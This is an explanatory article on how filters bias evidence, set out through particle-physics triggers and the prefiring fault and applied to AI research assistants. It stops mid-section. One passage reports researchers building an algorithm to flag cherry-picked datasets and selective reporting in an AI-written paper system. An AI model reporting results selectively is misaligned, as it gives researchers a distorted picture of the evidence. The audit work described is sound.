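# Auditing AI research assistants that filter scientific evidence: lessons from particle physics triggers

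## How triggers and AI assistants discard evidence before anyone sees it

Scientists increasingly work from material that a machine has already sorted. AI research assistants, programs built on large language models, search the literature, rank hypotheses, run analyses and select records from databases. Any step that decides which items go on to the next stage is a filter, whether a person or a program carries it out. Filters, such as a journal editor's selection of papers, are old and mostly useful, but they can cause selection bias, a difference between what the kept items suggest and what all the items would show. Auditing a filter means measuring that difference, which is difficult because nobody has looked at the discarded items.

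Particle physicists have dealt with an extreme version of this problem for decades. At the Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, protons collide far too often for anyone to record every collision. A real-time filter, called the trigger, decides which collisions to keep and permanently discards the rest. *Dumping Data Overboard* (Strassler, 2011) put the share of data erased within a second of collection at 99.999% or more. The experiments now keep a larger share, though still a tiny one, and physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012 from a similarly small fraction of the data. They have had to learn when to trust conclusions drawn from the little that a filter keeps, and users of AI assistants now need to learn the same thing.

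### From the beam to the disk

The Compact Muon Solenoid (CMS) is one of two large general-purpose detectors on the Large Hadron Collider's ring. Protons travel around the ring in bunches, and two bunches can cross inside CMS up to 40 million times a second, or once every 25 nanoseconds. The average is nearer 30 million because some slots in the beam stay empty. *Description and performance of the current CMS trigger* (Musich, 2024) describes running conditions in which about 64 pairs of protons collide in each crossing and the full record of the crossing, which physicists call an event, takes up about 1.2 megabytes.

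Suppose one of those 64 collisions makes a pair of muons, which are particles like electrons but heavier, and which pass through most of the detector. The full signals wait in short-lived electronic buffers while the Level-1 trigger, a set of custom hardware processors, works from a rough summary of data from the calorimeters, which measure energy, and the outer muon chambers. The summary leaves out the tracker, the innermost part of CMS, which records the paths of charged particles in fine detail. The hardware uses the summary to roughly reconstruct muons, electrons and jets (sprays of particles), then compares them with what CERN's *The CMS Trigger System for Run 3* describes as a "menu" of several hundred algorithms. One algorithm might require two muons above a certain momentum. The trigger must decide within about 4 microseconds, during which some 150 more crossings happen.

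Level-1 lets through about 100,000 events a second, and recently up to 110,000. If our two muons were too slow to satisfy anything on the menu, the event is rejected and cleared from the buffers. *The CMS Trigger System* (Dordevic, 2022) describes a rejected event as "lost forever".

If the event passes, CMS reads out the whole detector, including the tracker, and sends the data to a farm of commercial computers. Software on the farm reconstructs the event properly and tests it against a second menu of around 600 triggers. By Musich's figures, this takes 420 milliseconds on average, far longer than Level-1 takes. With 110,000 events arriving every second, about 46,000 are in progress at any moment, so the farm needs about 50,000 processors.

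Surviving events go to storage by one of several routes. According to CERN, CMS saves about 2,600 events a second for reconstruction within roughly two days and "parks" another 3,000 a second on disk until it has spare computing time. A further stream of up to 30,000 events a second keeps only a summary of about 7 kilobytes per event. Because of these separate routes, published figures for the surviving share disagree. Traczyk's *Smarter decisions at the speed of collisions* puts it at about one event in 20,000, while Musich's total of 7,500 events a second works out at roughly one in 5,000.

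CMS could not buy enough disks to store all its raw data. *Overview of the trigger and DAQ systems in CMS* (Trocino, 2025) puts the raw flow at about 30 terabytes a second, or some 2.6 million terabytes for every full day of running. The connection to disk carries a few gigabytes a second, thousands of times less. A stored event is also of little use until computers have reconstructed it and physicists have analysed it, so Trocino counts the sustainability of analysis as a limit alongside storage.

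Musich lists about 10 million b quarks produced each second but only 4,000 W bosons and a single Higgs boson, so most of what CMS discards is very familiar. This makes the loss less worrying, but only if the trigger menus are right about what to keep. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (Gerlach, Kauffman and Mallampalli, 2025) explains that CMS has added Level-1 algorithms that select unusual events of any kind, which gives some protection if the menus are wrong.

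### What an AI assistant can filter

A trigger filters raw data. An AI assistant can filter raw data, documents, hypotheses and finished analyses, and may filter all four in a single project.

Robin, a research agent from the nonprofit lab FutureHouse, is an example of an AI assistant that filters documents. Undark's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that Robin searched the literature and identified a possible treatment for a condition that causes vision loss, then proposed experiments and analysed the data. A scientist who starts from that candidate doesn't see whatever evidence Robin discarded while finding it. Deep research agents, which are language models that search, read and write a cited report over many steps, put their users in the same position on any subject.

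When a system generates more hypotheses than anyone could test, it filters them. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Discovery in Life Sciences* describes designs in which some language models propose ideas while others criticise, filter and refine them. One of these systems, SAGA, can revise its goal partway through a run if early results make the original objective look unproductive. The standard for keeping an idea may therefore change during the run, whereas a trigger menu would not normally change during a collision.

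An AI assistant that has finished its analyses filters evidence by choosing which results to include in the write-up. The AI Scientist-v2, from the Japanese company Sakana AI, runs experiments and writes the paper about them. Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, tested it with colleagues. Undark reports that the team built an algorithm to flag problems such as cherry-picked datasets and selective reporting of positive results.

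The case closest to a trigger is a search of DNA databases that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, announced on 23 September 2026. About 950 Claude agents worked in parallel for some 21 hours, looking for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that write DNA from an RNA template. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), the agents gathered more than 200,000 of these enzymes, picked out 3,500 candidate systems and wrote up 20 of them as reports for people to read. That is about one in 10,000, which happens to be in the same range as CMS. One of the 20 is a system from viruses that infect bacteria. Its function is still unknown, but it has a long row of evenly spaced DNA repeats that resembles part of CRISPR, the gene-editing tool.

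Anthropic's scientists had a good reason to want a new sort of filter. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues point out in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that conventional software sorts sequences by features chosen beforehand, so it misses oddities outside those features. A human expert might spot one by eye, but no expert can read billions of sequences. An agent that looks at the raw DNA and reacts to something odd could find such oddities at that scale, and by their account Claude found the repeats this way. Still, people had chosen the enzyme family before the search began, so a remarkable system with no reverse transcriptase in it could not have reached the final 20.

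Accounts differ on how much more than that people decided. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) credits Claude with the discovery "with only high-level direction from our scientists". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that it "is essentially the same finding" as his own unpublished work. Mestre had kept drafts and analyses on a private Claude account. Recul notes that he does not allege deliberate copying, and thinks it more likely that prior knowledge and human direction contributed more than the phrase "autonomous discovery" implies. Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin said these systems do "grunt work" well when specialists direct them, and pointed out that Anthropic's paper names six people, four of them senior molecular biologists. Gustavo Sudre, at King's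 College London, gave the AI more credit because the agent had only a general brief and decided for itself which features of the data were important.

Some of the disagreement may come from treating two stages of the work as one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic's Wet Lab and the Disputed Claude Enzyme Claim* (2026) quotes the technical report as describing a search "without human intervention", followed by a phase in which the authors directed the analysis and Claude wrote and ran the code. Anthropic has also stated that it did not train Claude on user transcripts and that its molecular biology team has no access to them. None of this settles who deserves credit, but for an audit the practical question is whose idea of "interesting" cut 200,000 enzymes down to 20. The list leans towards what the experts already suspected if they steered the search, or towards whatever Claude tends to select if the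 agents chose for themselves. Claude's tendencies are much harder to look up.

### Pass probability

A filter's bias can be expressed mathematically through its pass probability, the chance that it keeps an item given the item's properties. Physicists measure this probability for the items they want and call it efficiency. For example, according to CERN, one of the Level-1 algorithms catches around 80% of sufficiently energetic muons that first appear up to a metre from the beam line.

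Write *x* for the property of interest. Then

kept(*x*) ∝ true(*x*) × pass(*x*)

or, in words, the distribution among the kept items is proportional to the true distribution times the pass probability. (The ∝ is there because the shares have to be rescaled to add up to one.) If the pass probability is the same for every *x*, it cancels out, and the kept items are a fair miniature of the whole. Throwing away 99.99% of everything at random does no harm to the proportions. Throwing away a modest amount unevenly does.

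Suppose an AI assistant searches for 100 sound studies of a claim, 50 for it and 50 against. The pass probability is 0.3 for the supporting studies and 0.2 for the opposing ones, perhaps because the supporting studies use the same vocabulary as the question. On average, the assistant returns 50 × 0.3 = 15 studies for the claim and 50 × 0.2 = 10 against, so an even split looks like 60 to 40. All 25 studies are real and sound, and the assistant may have summarised each one perfectly, so someone who checked every citation would find nothing wrong.

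The split depends only on the ratio of the two pass probabilities. Values of 0.03 and 0.02 would give the same 60 to 40 split while returning a tenth as many studies, so the number of studies returned doesn't show whether the filter is fair. A larger literature doesn't correct the split either, and it makes the reader more confident in the wrong number. With 25 studies returned, the standard error on the 60% is about 10 percentage points, and a careful reader might consider the result compatible with an even split. Given 10,000 studies, again evenly divided, the same filter returns 2,500. The split is still 60 to 40, but the standard error falls to about 1 point.

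When evidence passes through several filters in a row, their biases multiply. Suppose that an assistant searches for studies, ranks them, and then chooses which to mention in its summary, and that each step favours the supporting side by 3 to 2. If the evidence divides evenly, supporting studies will outnumber opposing ones by 27 to 8 in the summary. They will make up about 77% of the studies mentioned, even though no single step looks badly biased.

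If the pass probabilities are known, dividing by them corrects the distortion on average. This fails when a pass probability is zero. The DNA search could not have returned a system without a reverse transcriptase, however common such systems are, so nobody could calculate how many there were from the 20 reports.

### Lost evidence and ignored evidence

No full record exists of a collision that fails Level-1, so the rejection cannot be reversed. A literature search is reversible because the papers it skips are still in their journals, just as the enzymes that Claude's agents passed over are still in the database. Anyone with a reason to check them can still do so.

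Many filtering steps fall between fully reversible and fully irreversible. CMS keeps all of its parked events for later processing, but the events it keeps as 7-kilobyte summaries permanently lose more than 99% of their detail. CMS has also begun to record the rough Level-1 summary for every crossing, so a little information now survives even about what its irreversible filter rejects. With AI assistants, a hypothesis that one model proposed and another rejected may exist only in the log of that session, and it is permanently lost if nobody saves the log.

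Reversible filtering is potentially much safer than permanent deletion, but only if someone goes back to the rejects. The formula for the kept distribution has no term for what happened to them, so a reader with 15 studies for a claim and 10 against will draw the same conclusion whether the other 75 are stored on a server or deleted. There are two reasons to expect that people mostly won't look again. First, the kept items are true, relevant and plentiful, so readers have no cue that anything is missing. Second, people hand the sorting to a machine because there is too much to go through by hand. Yoon and colleagues note that DNA databases of the kind they searched double in size every four years, which further discourages rereading the discards.

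The mistakes of a reversible filter are fairly easy to correct when somebody checks for them. Anthropic describes a case study in which a team asked several AI agents, including Claude and GPT, to fetch sequence data from NCBI Virus, a public database that virologists use for surveillance and for designing diagnostic tests. Even the strongest models were not consistently accurate enough to build a reliable dataset. When the team gave the agents a conventional, rule-based retrieval tool, accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The fix was easy because the sequences had been in the database all along. But the team found the problem because it set out to measure accuracy. A virologist who had simply asked for the data would have had a plausible-looking dataset and no particular reason to doubt it.

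## How expectations built into a trigger limit what can be discovered

Physicists can't recover collisions that a Level-1 trigger rejects, so the trigger menu limits what they can discover. They write the menu in advance, based largely on theoretical predictions.

### How physicists write a trigger menu

A trigger menu is a list of conditions, and the trigger keeps any event that meets at least one of them. In *Lessons from the Large Hadron Collider for model-based experimentation*, the philosopher of science Koray Karaca describes how physicists chose the conditions for ATLAS, the other large general-purpose detector on the ring. They started from a particle that some theory predicts, worked out what it should decay into, and required those decay products to have energies seldom seen in ordinary collisions.

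For example, the Standard Model, the established theory of particle physics, predicts that a Higgs boson sometimes decays into two photons. ATLAS's 2003 design report includes a matching trigger entry, 2γ20i, which requires at least two photons, isolated from other particles, each with at least 20 GeV of energy measured at right angles to the beam. (One GeV is roughly the energy equivalent of a proton's mass.) Supersymmetry, a proposed extension of the Standard Model, predicts particles that would decay into jets and something invisible. For these, the entry j70+xE70 requires a jet of at least 70 GeV and at least 70 GeV of missing energy, the imbalance that an escaping particle leaves. ATLAS has updated its menu constantly since then, so these thresholds are out of date, but the entries show how predicted decays were turned into trigger requirements.

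A single entry in the trigger menu can serve many theories. A condition requiring one isolated electron above 25 GeV picks up some Higgs decays, top quarks, and the hypothetical heavy particles W′ and Z′. The menu also had entries meant for physics that no current model predicts, but those required high energies too. Below about 10 GeV, ATLAS relied on prescales, rules that keep only one in every N events meeting a condition. Because the chance of keeping an event is known, prescales work well for measuring common processes, but they work badly for finding rare ones. With a prescale of 1,000, ATLAS would record about one event every two years from a new process that produced 500 low-energy events a year.

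Triggers emphasize energy partly because low-energy collisions are so common that they would use up all the recording capacity. There is also a theoretical reason. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis (2025) write in *DECADE* that trigger designers often assume interesting collisions produce heavier or faster particles than the background does. They note that searches for heavy new particles have so far found nothing significant, and that theorists have renewed their interest in models where the new physics appears at lower momentum. If one of those models is right, trigger menus have been discarding most of the evidence for it.

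### Particles that decay too late

Menus also contain expectations about where and when a particle decays. Many heavy particles that physicists study decay almost at once, so their products seem to fly straight out of the collision point. Some theories, including several proposed to explain dark matter, predict long-lived particles that would travel millimetres or metres before decaying. They could decay in the middle of the detector or leave it intact.

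Ordinary triggers mostly miss long-lived particles, and *Strategy and performance of the CMS long-lived particle trigger program* (CMS Collaboration, 2026) explains that computing time is a large part of the reason. A charged particle leaves a series of hits in the layers of the tracker, and software has to work out which hits belong together. If every track must point back to the beam line, there are relatively few combinations to try. Without that rule, the number of combinations grows enormously and the software can't finish in time. The trigger therefore normally keeps the rule, and the software may never reconstruct a track that starts 10 centimetres from the beam. This sensible shortcut excludes most long-lived particles even if nobody assumed that they don't exist.

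The tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron, is one example. CMS's standard software recognises a tau by the particles it decays into and requires those particles to come from the collision point, so it misses taus produced elsewhere. During Run 2, the data-taking period from 2015 to 2018, CMS had no trigger for such displaced taus when they decayed into hadrons (particles made of quarks), and analysts could study these events only if they happened to pass another trigger. For Run 3, which began in 2022, CMS loosened the requirement and added a track search that doesn't assume particles start at the collision point. In simulations, these changes raised the share of events caught by about 30% for taus whose paths miss the beam line by up to a centimetre. At 10 centimetres, the gain was close to zero.

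CMS made larger gains with displaced jets. The new triggers select pairs of jets in which each jet has at most one track from the collision point. In simulated decays of a Higgs boson into two light long-lived particles, they catch 4 to 17 times as many events as the Run 2 triggers did, depending on the particles' mass and lifetime. A search using only the 2022 data, about a quarter of the amount collected in Run 2, was up to ten times more sensitive to such decays than earlier searches. Better analysis may account for some of that improvement, but a search with so little data would probably not have done as well with the old triggers.

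Even so, the displaced-jet triggers keep only about 0.4% to 1% of these Higgs decays when the typical decay distance is under a metre. Most of the loss happens at Level-1. It has no track data, so its energy threshold has to be high, and these decays often don't reach it.

CMS has partly overcome this limit by using time in place of energy. A slow, heavy particle that decays on its way out delivers its energy to the hadron calorimeter late. The upgraded calorimeter can time a pulse to half a nanosecond, and a new Level-1 algorithm selects jets that have parts arriving more than about 6 nanoseconds late or that deposit energy only in the calorimeter's deeper layers. Few ordinary jets do either, so CMS could lower its energy thresholds from 180 to 60 GeV for a single jet and from 360 to 200 GeV for the summed momentum of all jets. For one benchmark particle, this let Level-1 accept up to four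 times as many decays.

Together, the long-lived particle triggers took up about 10% of CMS's standard data stream in a run in October 2024. Roughly 79% of the events they added to it would not have passed any other kind of trigger. This suggests that the old trigger menu was narrow in a way that more running time would not have fixed.

The triggers for long-lived particles also rely on narrow expectations. One targets charged particles that vanish partway through the tracker, but its real-time software requires at least five hits, so it does worse on tracks that vanish after four layers. CMS also runs triggers for moments when no proton bunches are crossing, because someone thought that a particle might come to rest in the detector and decay later. CMS has widened its trigger menu by adding one expected signature at a time, so the menu has no entry for a signature nobody has imagined.

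### Whether a theory-based menu can still explore

Philosophers of science have argued about whether this sort of selection can count as exploration. The phrase "exploratory experimentation" entered the literature in the 1990s to describe work such as Ampère's experiments with magnetic needles, where researchers vary the conditions and look for regularities before they have a proper theory. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider, by contrast, already have a very detailed theory and use it to decide which data to record.

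Karaca (2016), in *A Case Study in Experimental Exploration*, argues that ATLAS still explores. Karaca calls a procedure exploratory if it widens the range of results that an experiment could produce. ATLAS's selection clearly depends on theory, since models supply the signatures, but no single model determines the menu. The menu follows a strategy of covering the predictions of many models at once, and the single-electron entry shows that a trigger can select events far beyond the prediction that first suggested it. Karaca concludes that a selection can depend heavily on theory without being driven by it, and that the theory may even help it explore.

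Whether a menu "widens" anything depends on what it is compared with. ATLAS's menu is very wide compared with one written only for the Higgs boson, though any menu is drastically narrower than the full set of collisions. The CMS menu of Run 2 was also wide by Karaca's standard, yet it had no entry for a displaced tau. The criterion can therefore rank one menu above another, but it doesn't establish whether a menu is wide enough for somebody to draw conclusions from what it failed to find.

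*The epistemological significance of exploratory experimentation*, by the physicist Beauchemin and the philosopher Staley, argues that whether a procedure is exploratory depends on what the investigators are trying to do, not on the procedure itself. The paper's main example is the model-independent search, in which analysts look for any departure from the Standard Model in some class of events. Such a search is exploratory because the analysts give up some chance of finding a particular predicted particle for a better chance of finding something unanticipated.

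Two teams could analyze the same photon pairs, selected by the same trigger, in different ways. One tests whether a Higgs boson of a given mass explains them, while the other scans all masses for any unexplained excess. Beauchemin and Staley's account sensibly classifies only the scan as exploratory. Karaca's criterion applies to the trigger, so it doesn't distinguish between the two analyses.

When a filter is irreversible, though, the selection stage that Karaca examines matters more than the later analysis. The scanning team can find surprises only among the events it has. If a new particle decays into two photons of 10 GeV each, a trigger that requires 20 GeV has already discarded nearly all of those events, and the analysis cannot recover them, however open it is. Beauchemin and Staley's own framework supports this point. They hold that investigators must keep asking whether their resources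 are adequate to their aims, and recorded data are one of those resources. A trigger menu that is adequate for testing the Higgs hypothesis may be a poor basis for reporting that a broad search found nothing new.

Physicists still have reason to use theory when they select data. *Signature-Based Model-Independent Searches at the Large Hadron Collider* (2022) argues that even searches designed to avoid favouring particular new theories will probably miss what they are looking for unless they use theory about it. To find departures from the Standard Model, an analyst has to know quite precisely what the model predicts.

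### Triggers that select whatever is unusual

Another approach uses machine learning to keep events that are unlike most others, without specifying a signature to look for. CMS now runs two such algorithms at Level-1, AXOL1TL and CICADA. *Unsupervised anomaly detection for real-time data acquisition in the CMS experiment* (CMS Collaboration, August 2026) describes how they work and what they collected in 2024.

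AXOL1TL and CICADA start from different inputs. AXOL1TL takes a fixed-length list of the objects that Level-1 has already reconstructed, such as muons, electrons and jets. CICADA uses a coarse picture of the energy in 4,032 calorimeter towers, before any other algorithm has grouped that energy into jets, so it can preserve odd patterns that the grouping would lose. But muons deposit little energy in the calorimeter, so they will hardly affect CICADA's output.

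CMS trains both on zero-bias data, which are collisions recorded at random, without labeling any as interesting or dull. The basic tool is an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each event into a few numbers and then uses them to approximate the original. Because those numbers can't hold every detail, the network can do well on average only by learning the most common patterns, so it reconstructs common events accurately and unusual ones badly.

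The size of the rebuilding error can serve as an anomaly score, but a full autoencoder is bulky for hardware that must respond in well under a microsecond. For CICADA, CMS first trains a large autoencoder and then trains a much smaller network to predict its score directly. For AXOL1TL, the engineers keep only the first half of the network, the encoder. AXOL1TL is a *variational* autoencoder, which means that training pushes the encoder to place ordinary events near the origin of a small abstract space. In the version that ran in 2024, the score was the squared distance from that origin:

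score = μ₁² + μ₂² + …

where the μ's are the coordinates that the encoder gives the event. Both algorithms produce their scores within 50 to 80 nanoseconds.

CMS then keeps the events that score above a threshold. The team defined five thresholds, from very loose to very tight, to control how many events each algorithm would let through. The available bandwidth therefore partly determines how strange an event must be to be kept.

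During 2024 the two algorithms selected more than four billion events. Almost 740 million of those would otherwise have been lost because no other Level-1 algorithm selected them. Many of these extra events lie below the energy thresholds of the conventional menu, where physicists previously had very little data. CMS also found that AXOL1TL picks out known particles without being instructed to. Nobody knows yet whether the sample contains anything new. CMS says that finding out will take statistical analysis of many events, since no single odd collision can establish a new particle.

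The same figures show that Level-1 was already accepting more than 80% of the events the anomaly triggers selected. CMS attributes this to the algorithms' tendency to select busy, high-energy events, most of which the conventional menu catches anyway. Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis explain that the number of collisions falls steeply as momentum and particle count rise, so energetic events are rare in the training data and an algorithm that scores events by rarity will score them highly. Although CMS removed the hand-written preference for high energy, the statistics of the training sample reintroduced much of it.

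CMS acknowledges that the choices of training data, inputs and network design each add some bias. The scores also drift when the number of simultaneous collisions or the detector's response changes. Ordinary events can then start to look odd, and the same threshold will keep a different mixture of events, so CMS has to monitor the scores and retrain the networks from time to time.

Retraining and redesign also change what counts as an anomaly. According to *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (Giacalone, 2026), the 2025 version of AXOL1TL scores events by the rebuilding error instead of the distance used in 2024. An event could pass under one definition and fail under the other, so anyone combining data from the two years needs a separate pass probability for each. The 2025 version does better on most of the simulated signals that CMS used for comparison, which come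 from theoretical models. If CMS picks versions by such comparisons, theory has some influence even over a trigger that never uses a predicted signal in training.

ATLAS has been more cautious. Its first anomaly trigger, GELATO, applies one network at Level-1 and a simpler autoencoder to the events that pass. ATLAS trained both on 2024 data from an "enhanced-bias" sample, chosen to over-represent energetic collisions. Giacalone gives GELATO's current rates as one event a second at Level-1 and one every ten seconds after the software stage. The targets are 500 and 10 events a second, respectively. GELATO is mainly a trial of the method until its rates get closer to those targets.

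### Removing the preference for energy

Clarke Hall and Konstantinidis propose a correction called DECADE ("decorrelated anomaly detection"). It replaces the single threshold of an ordinary anomaly trigger with one that depends on the event's energy, so it compares each event only with others of similar energy.

Let *y* be the anomaly score and *x* the quantities that the conventional triggers already use, such as the momentum of the most energetic jet. DECADE keeps an event if *y* > *Y*(*x*), where the threshold *Y*(*x*) satisfies

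P(*y* > *Y*(*x*) | *x*) = *q*

for background events. In words, the same fraction *q* of background events passes at every value of *x*, so the ones that DECADE keeps have the same spread of energies as the full set. Suppose that the top 0.5% of scores begins at 2 for events with a 30 GeV jet and at 6 for events with a 90 GeV jet. An event that scores 3 is then remarkable if its jet has 30 GeV and unremarkable if its jet has 90 GeV, and DECADE keeps it only in the first case. A set of small decision trees learns the thresholds from background data. The anomaly detector itself needs no retraining.

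The two physicists tested the idea on simulated collisions with only two conventional triggers, one for jets above 100 GeV and one for photons above 30 GeV. They allowed the anomaly trigger 1,350 events a second that neither conventional trigger had caught. Such events made up 83% of its selections without the correction and 95% with it. Both figures are far above the share in CMS's real data, partly because the simulation had only two other triggers to overlap with. DECADE greatly improved the chance of catching low-mass photon pairs with no more than one jet, including in regions where the conventional triggers caught few or none. It did slightly worse than the uncorrected detector on energetic events with several jets. The physicists estimate that the correction would take about 8 nanoseconds in hardware.

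DECADE evens out the pass probability only in the quantities that its users choose, and in other quantities to the extent that they are correlated with those. If the detector also favours events where particles emerge at certain angles, DECADE will mostly preserve that preference unless somebody suspects it and adds angle to *x*. DECADE also evens out the pass probability only for background. A new kind of particle that the underlying detector scores as ordinary will be lost at any energy.

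### A menu that changes while data are being taken

All these triggers use thresholds that stay fixed until a person changes them. But as a beam circulates over several hours, it loses protons, fewer of them collide at each crossing, and both jet energies and anomaly scores fall, so a fixed threshold lets through fewer and fewer events. In *Towards a Self-Driving Trigger at the LHC*, Emami, Tosciri and colleagues (2026) propose a controller that resets the thresholds automatically as conditions change.

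In its simplest form, the controller compares the rate of accepted events with a target of 100,000 a second after each batch, then raises or lowers the threshold roughly in proportion to the error. On simulated collisions, this collected up to 70% more of the desired signal events than a fixed threshold. On real CMS collisions from 2016, with simulated signals matched to them, the gain was up to 25%.

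With several triggers sharing the bandwidth, many combinations of thresholds give the right total rate, so the controller needs some way to choose. Emami and colleagues have it minimise a cost, which in one version is

cost = |rate − target| / (4,000 per second) + (1 − signal efficiency) / 0.05

Under this formula, missing the target rate by 4,000 events a second counts as much as losing 5 percentage points of signal. The "signal" consists of two simulated processes, pairs of top quarks and a hypothetical decay of the Higgs boson that ends in four b quarks, so the controller will keep adjusting the menu to suit those two. In another version, the team reserves half the bandwidth for events that only the anomaly trigger catches, which leaves some room for unexpected events. In both versions, the physicists' expectations have moved from the menu to the formula, where a short list of weights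 and examples determines every threshold.

An auditor of such a system would have to treat the pass probability as depending on time as well as on the event. The longest run in the test contained about two million events in batches of 20,000, so the thresholds could change around a hundred times in 16 and a half hours. Correcting for the selection would require the exact settings for every batch. Emami and colleagues leave open how best to keep those records and how occasional human intervention would fit in. A fixed menu is easier to read, but its pass probability isn't constant either, and their controller kept signal efficiency steadier than constant thresholds did.

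A controller of this kind could also hide faults. With a fixed menu, a noisy piece of the detector pushes up the trigger rate, and the operators notice. A controller that holds the rate constant would raise the threshold instead, so the rate would look normal while the trigger rejected good events. The operators would need some other alarm, such as a record of how far the thresholds had moved.

### Whether any filter can be free of expectations

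A random filter comes closest to having no expectations, but physicists can't rely on one for discoveries. By Musich's figures, the collider makes about one Higgs boson a second and CMS stores roughly one crossing in 5,000. If CMS chose those crossings at random, it would record a Higgs boson about once every 83 minutes, and most of these would be indistinguishable from background. Any filter that does better has to favour some events over others, using criteria supplied by a person or a system.

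Even random selection isn't completely neutral. Emami and colleagues used a zero-bias sample, which comes from a trigger that fires at random, but only when a filled bunch of protons is passing through. The sample therefore misses any particle that stopped in the detector and decayed during a gap in the beam. Networks trained on such data learn only what is normal during crossings.

Any filter selective enough to be useful, including an anomaly trigger, relies on expectations about what is worth keeping. The anomaly triggers are still a real advance, because their expectations differ from those of the people who wrote the conventional trigger menu, and that difference produced 740 million extra events. Physicists can also list most of what goes into these triggers: the inputs, the training sample, the definition of the score and the threshold. A language model that picks out surprising papers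 or promising hypotheses also gets its standard of what is surprising from its training data and prompt. It has no equivalent menu for an auditor to read, so the auditor has to infer the standard from what the model keeps and rejects.

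## A trigger fault that removed the evidence of itself

The trigger biases described so far come from rules that worked as intended, but faults can also bias a trigger. In 2016 and 2017 the CMS Level-1 trigger lost some events it was supposed to keep, and CMS didn't recognise the problem until early 2018. Physicists call the fault prefiring because the trigger fired one crossing too soon. An appendix to the CMS Collaboration's *Performance of the CMS Level-1 trigger in proton-proton collisions* (2020) explains the fault.

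### How the trigger came to fire early

The trouble began in the electromagnetic calorimeter, where about 76,000 lead tungstate crystals measure the energy of electrons and photons. A particle that hits a crystal makes a flash of light, which electronics turn into a pulse. The pulse lasts for several crossings, so a chip on the detector has to work out which crossing produced it (*Performance of the CMS electromagnetic calorimeter in pp collisions*, 2024). The chip does this for strips of five crystals at a time. Level-1 then receives a compressed summary of the energy in each crossing.

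Radiation slowly makes the crystals less transparent, and during Run 2 it also changed the shape of the pulses, so that they seemed to arrive slightly early. CMS physicists regularly measured this shift and corrected for it offline, when they reconstructed stored events, but nobody corrected for it in the summaries sent to Level-1. The offset kept growing, most of all in the crystals nearest the beam. Within about 9 degrees of the beam line, a rising share of pulses eventually appeared early enough for the electronics to assign their energy to the previous crossing, 25 nanoseconds before the real one.

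Suppose a collision sends an energetic jet close to the beam line. Level-1 assigns the jet's energy to the previous crossing, where it looks like an electron or a large energy imbalance, and accepts that crossing. To stop the detector's buffers from overflowing, CMS doesn't let Level-1 accept more than one crossing in any three consecutive ones, or more than two in any 25. The crossing with the jet comes immediately after an accepted one, so the trigger can't accept it, whatever it contains.

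CMS reads out the earlier crossing instead. That crossing usually holds only an ordinary collision, so the software stage will probably reject it, in which case neither crossing is saved to disk. The false alarms would have been hard to notice because the software stage was already rejecting about 99% of what Level-1 sent it.

Sometimes the misplaced energy was too small to set off the trigger. CMS could then still record the right crossing, but Level-1 measured less energy in that crossing and was more likely to reject it. CMS's standard measurements of trigger efficiency account for this milder effect by comparing what Level-1 found with what the full detector recorded, but they couldn't account for prefiring itself because it kept the right crossing from being recorded.

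### Why the standard check could not see the loss

Physicists have only the events the trigger kept, so CMS measures most of its trigger efficiencies with a method called tag-and-probe. The method uses a particle that decays into two similar pieces, commonly the Z boson, which has a precisely known mass and can decay into a pair of muons. *Performance of the CMS muon trigger system in proton-proton collisions* (2021) describes the procedure. Analysts take recorded events containing two muons whose combined mass is between 81 and 101 GeV, close to that of the Z. They choose one muon that passed the trigger as the tag, then check whether the other, called the probe, also passed.

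The tag was enough to get the event recorded, so the probe had no need to pass. The share of probes that did pass is therefore a fair estimate of the efficiency for a single muon. If that efficiency is ε and CMS detects *N* such pairs, then

both pass = ε²*N*

exactly one passes = 2ε(1 − ε)*N*

neither passes = (1 − ε)²*N*

CMS doesn't record events in the last group with this trigger, but the other two groups are enough to calculate both ε and *N*:

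ε = 2 × both / (2 × both + one)

With 10,000 muon pairs and an efficiency of 90%, both muons pass in 8,100 events and only one passes in 1,800. The formula gives 16,200/18,000, or 90%. Analysts can then work out that 100 more events must have gone unrecorded, so tag-and-probe can measure some losses that nobody saw.

The calculation assumes that the two muons pass or fail independently. *Luminosity determination using Z boson production at the CMS experiment* (2023) tested this with events recorded by a trigger on missing momentum. That trigger ignores muons, so the sample included pairs in which neither muon had passed. The data agreed with simulations in which the correlation changed the result by 0.1% to 0.2%.

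Prefiring breaks the method in another way, because it removes the tag and the probe together. Suppose that a fault blocks a fifth of these events, regardless of what the muons do:

| | Pairs produced | Both pass | One passes | Neither passes | Measured efficiency | Calculated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 10,000 | 8,100 | 1,800 | 100 | 90% | 10,000 |
| Fault blocks 20% | 10,000 | 6,480 | 1,440 | 80 | 90% | 8,000 |

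The fault shrinks every group by the same factor, so the factor cancels out of the formula. Analysts would measure the right efficiency for the remaining events but miss 2,000 others.

The missing-momentum trigger wouldn't have helped. CMS applies its buffer rules after combining the decisions of all the Level-1 algorithms, so a blocked crossing is blocked for all of them, including a trigger that fires at random. CMS also counts collisions using detectors that have their own readout, and that count might have revealed a shortfall. But muons deposit little energy in the calorimeter, so the loss among muon pairs was probably too small to attract attention.

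CMS monitored its trigger closely, so carelessness doesn't explain the delay. Physicists were on shift around the clock to watch the rate of each trigger algorithm, and software ran statistical tests for odd distributions. Another team certified the data before use, partly by comparing tag-and-probe efficiencies with expected values. The calorimeter's trigger system was operational more than 99.9% of the time during Run 2, but that figure measures only whether the system was running, and it kept running while it assigned energy to the wrong crossing.

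### The events that could not prefire

CMS measured the loss using the same rules that had caused it. Suppose the crossing of interest is numbered 0 and the ones before it −1, −2 and −3. If Level-1 accepts crossing −3 for some unrelated reason, the rules forbid it to accept −2 or −1. Early energy in crossing −1 then can't make the trigger accept that crossing and so block crossing 0, when the trigger is free to accept again. CMS calls an event recorded this way "unprefirable".

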